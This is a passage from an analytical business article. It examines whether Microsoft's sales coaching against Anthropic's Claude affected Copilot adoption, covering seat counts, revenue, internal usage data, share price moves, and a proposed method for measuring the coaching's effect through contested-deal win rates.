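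E7 also makes the seat count harder to interpret. A company that buys the bundle for its security tools, or for control over agents, also gets Copilot seats. Those seats count as Copilot sales even if the company prefers Claude and keeps paying for it. E7 went on sale on 1 May, so it may have contributed to the jump in seats that quarter.

### What Copilot earns

Microsoft reported in the spring that its AI business was on course for $37 billion in annual sales, up 123% in a year. At the list price of $30 a month, 20 million Copilot seats would bring in $7.2 billion a year, or about a fifth of that. The true share was probably lower, because large customers negotiate discounts. Most of Microsoft's AI revenue therefore came from elsewhere, presumably Azure, which earns money by running other companies' models and software.

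At list price, 30 million seats would be worth $10.8 billion a year, or $2.7 billion a quarter. Microsoft's total revenue in the quarter to September was $92.3 billion, according to *FY27 Q1*, its October earnings release. Even a very successful sales pitch would be hard to detect in that total.

The release also reports 17% growth in revenue from Microsoft 365's business subscriptions, which is a better indicator of Copilot's effect. *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) puts the number of paid seats at 470 million, only about 4% above January's figure, so most of the revenue growth came from customers paying more per seat. Some bought Copilot, some moved to a more expensive bundle, and some paid a higher price for what they already had. The release doesn't show how much each contributed.

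Azure's revenue grew by 48%, compared with 40% in the spring. The faster growth doesn't show that customers preferred Microsoft's products to its rivals', because OpenAI and Anthropic are large Azure customers and Azure can grow when they sell more.

Anthropic's sales were running at $81 billion a year in October, more than seven times what Microsoft would earn if customers paid list price for all their Copilot seats. But this comparison overstates Anthropic's lead over Copilot, because much of Anthropic's business is programming tools and models that other companies build into their own software, and its total includes what Microsoft pays for Claude in Copilot.

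### Microsoft's data on Claude in Office

The most direct evidence on Claude's popularity in Office is Microsoft's internal data on Anthropic's features inside the Office apps, such as email sorting. The Information reported on the data in mid-November, under a headline that said Claude was "stalling" against Copilot. *Microsoft-Daten* (Seyfferth, 2026), a German account of the report, names Word, Excel and Outlook as apps where Claude had failed to match Copilot.

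Copilot's lead is unsurprising because Microsoft builds it into the apps and has sold it since 2023. The Claude add-ins only had their full release in May 2026, and an administrator usually has to approve them. It would be more worrying for Anthropic if the add-ins weren't growing, because a new product with a small base should grow easily.

How worrying this is depends on what Microsoft can see. It distributes the add-ins, so it can count installations and presumably track how often people open them. It also handles the connector's requests, so it can probably tell whether people use Claude inside Office.

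Microsoft can see much less of how people use Claude outside its Office apps. If an analyst stops using Claude's Excel add-in and gives the same workbook to Claude Cowork on a laptop, Microsoft's data could show that Claude lost a user, even though the analyst still uses it. The same could happen when someone uploads a contract to Claude's website or moves a budget to Google Sheets. Microsoft counts an employee who selects Claude from Copilot's menu as a Copilot user, even though Anthropic gets paid.

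The data also came too early to measure the effect of Anthropic's November launch. The Information published its report the following week, so the figures could include at most a few days of the new tools. One aim of those tools is to keep work out of Office altogether. International Business Times' *Microsoft Stock Fell After Anthropic Launches Claude Sheets to Rival Excel* (2026) explains that teams used to move Claude's drafts into another application to finish them, and Claude then lost track of the changes. With Claude Sheets, they can continue in Claude. If many teams do, use of the Office add-ins could fall while use of Claude for office work rises.

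Microsoft's data still counts against the idea that Claude was quickly replacing Copilot inside Office, but it doesn't show why this wasn't happening. Salespeople may have talked customers out of Claude, but Copilot had also improved, and Microsoft had tightened its rules on outside apps.

### The fall in Microsoft's shares

Investors were more worried than the usage data would justify. On 10 November, the day of Anthropic's launch, Microsoft's shares fell by more than 3% at one point and closed down 2.2%, according to 凤凰网. About an hour into the next day's trading, they had lost another 2.2%, 每日经济新闻 reported in *微软股价在上一交易日收跌2.2%后再跌2.2%* (2026).

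The reaction was mild compared with January, when the shares lost 10% in a day. Share prices move for many reasons, and not every investor saw the launch as a threat. The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman remained optimistic about Microsoft, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic新品引发微软股价下跌 但阿克曼仍看好其前景* (2026).

The fall in Microsoft's shares is consistent with its usage data. The data described what people had already done in Office, while investors were pricing the profits Microsoft might make over many years. A spreadsheet tool that Anthropic calls fairly basic could still worry investors if they expect it to improve as quickly as Claude Code did.

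### Whether companies choose one supplier

Customers do not always choose between Copilot and Claude. A company might buy Copilot for 10,000 office workers and Claude for 500 programmers, and both suppliers would report a new customer.

Kanchwala's *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool* describes Anthropic as the leader in adoption by American businesses. Adoption rankings usually count companies, while Microsoft counts seats, which probably explains how Anthropic can lead in one count and Microsoft in the other. Volkswagen would count as one company in an adoption ranking, and its 330,000 employees would account for about 1% of all Copilot seats. A ranking of companies is also little evidence of which assistant their employees use in Excel.

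Customers of Foundry, Microsoft's service for companies that build their own AI software, appear to use several suppliers. Nadella said in October that the number of customers building agents with more than one model had grown about fivefold in a year, and that revenue from open models had grown about tenfold. This supports his argument that businesses want a choice of models, including cheap ones. But companies that build AI software are more likely to compare models than companies that buy a finished assistant. In Copilot, 90% of requests go through Auto, which leaves the choice of model to Microsoft.

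Two of Anthropic's biggest corporate customers have been reducing their use of Claude, according to The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude*. Microsoft had planned to spend $1 billion a year on Anthropic's technology for its own staff but cut that by a third, the article reports. The number of Meta employees using Claude Code fell from about 60,000 to 30,000.

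This is poor evidence for most buyers, though a salesperson could present it as proof that large companies are moving away from Claude. Microsoft and Meta both develop their own AI tools and want their staff to use them, which is a reason to switch that a bank or a hospital doesn't have. Even after the cut, Microsoft would still spend roughly $670 million a year on Claude for its employees, which is hard to reconcile with the view that Claude is a bad product.

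### Why sales figures don't show whether the coaching worked

The most basic problem is that the October results covered only the first 11 weeks after the meeting, while Microsoft estimates that a typical Copilot sale takes nine months. A sale that began the day after the meeting would therefore close around April 2027. Coaching could still have helped with sales already under way, but its main effect, if any, would come later.

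Copilot was also changing. Microsoft cut its response time by 25% in the quarter before the meeting, which may have done more to answer complaints about speed than what salespeople said about Claude. By July, Microsoft had also begun a partial switch to MAI models, which Campus Technology's *Microsoft Moving to Internally Developed AI Models in Office Apps* (2026) covered. New models from OpenAI and Anthropic followed in the autumn. Nadella's December admission about Excel, which Grumiaux reported, also suggests why customers might have bought more once the models improved.

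Prices changed at the same time. The E7 bundle made Copilot cheaper for companies that wanted everything in it. In early July, Windows Latest reported a price rise for Microsoft 365 that included more AI features, whether or not customers had asked for them. On 1 December Microsoft turned on usage-based billing by default for Copilot Business, the version for companies with up to 300 seats, with an adjustable limit of 4,000 credits per user per month. Customers who pay more because of this will raise Microsoft's revenue even if Copilot gains no new customers.

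Microsoft also changed its sales methods in other ways. On the October call, Hood mentioned "changes in our sales motion" for Microsoft 365, by which she meant teaching customers when to use a seat and when to pay by usage, not criticising competitors. She also mentioned a new division, Frontier Co. (unrelated to OpenAI's Frontier), that sends engineers to work with customers. A rise in sales could come from this help, from the new quotas or from the comparison with Claude.

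The criticism began before July, as Althoff's email and Spataro's remarks about Claude Cowork show. Microsoft also has a web page that compares Copilot with Claude, using a simulated video from late April, and calls Copilot an "end-to-end" solution. Some salespeople were probably making the same case to customers before anyone coached them to. If so, comparing sales before and after 14 July would understate the argument's effect.

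### How Microsoft could measure the effect

To tell whether the pitch has worked, Microsoft would need to look at contested deals, in which the customer was seriously considering a rival's assistant. The simplest measure is the win rate, the share of those deals in which the customer chooses Copilot. A rise in the win rate after July would be better evidence than a rise in total seats, which include customers who never considered a rival's assistant. But improvements to Copilot would also raise the win rate.

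A comparison between regions would deal with most of that problem. Suppose Microsoft had coached half its regions in July and the other half the following January, choosing them at random. Every region would have sold the same product at the same prices. These invented win rates show how the calculation works:

| Regions | Before July | July to December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coached in July | 50% | 58% | +8 points |
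| Not coached until January | 50% | 55% | +5 points |

The regions without coaching improved by five points, presumably because Copilot got better, so only three of the eight points gained in the coached regions could be credited to the coaching. A manager who looked only at the first row would think the coaching had worked almost three times as well as it did.

An effect of three percentage points is also hard to tell from chance. With win rates near 50%, Microsoft would need about 8,700 contested deals in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For an effect of five points, about 3,100 in each group would be enough. Microsoft may have that many deals with small businesses, but probably not with companies the size of Volkswagen.

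The July meeting appears to have reached the whole sales force at once, so Microsoft has no uncoached regions to compare with coached ones. It could still compare its results against different rivals. If Andreou's specific criticisms of Claude persuaded customers, Microsoft's win rate against Claude should have risen more than its win rate against Gemini. This test is weaker than a regional comparison because Claude and Gemini also changed in different ways during those months.

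Microsoft's recorded win rate against Claude could rise without any customer changing its mind. Salespeople who have just heard a presentation about Claude may start listing it as a competitor in deals where they would previously have left that field blank, and many of those deals would be easy wins. Microsoft could avoid this by asking customers which products they considered. It should also check a year later whether they renewed their seats and whether they bought Claude anyway, since a customer who pays for both has not rejected either.
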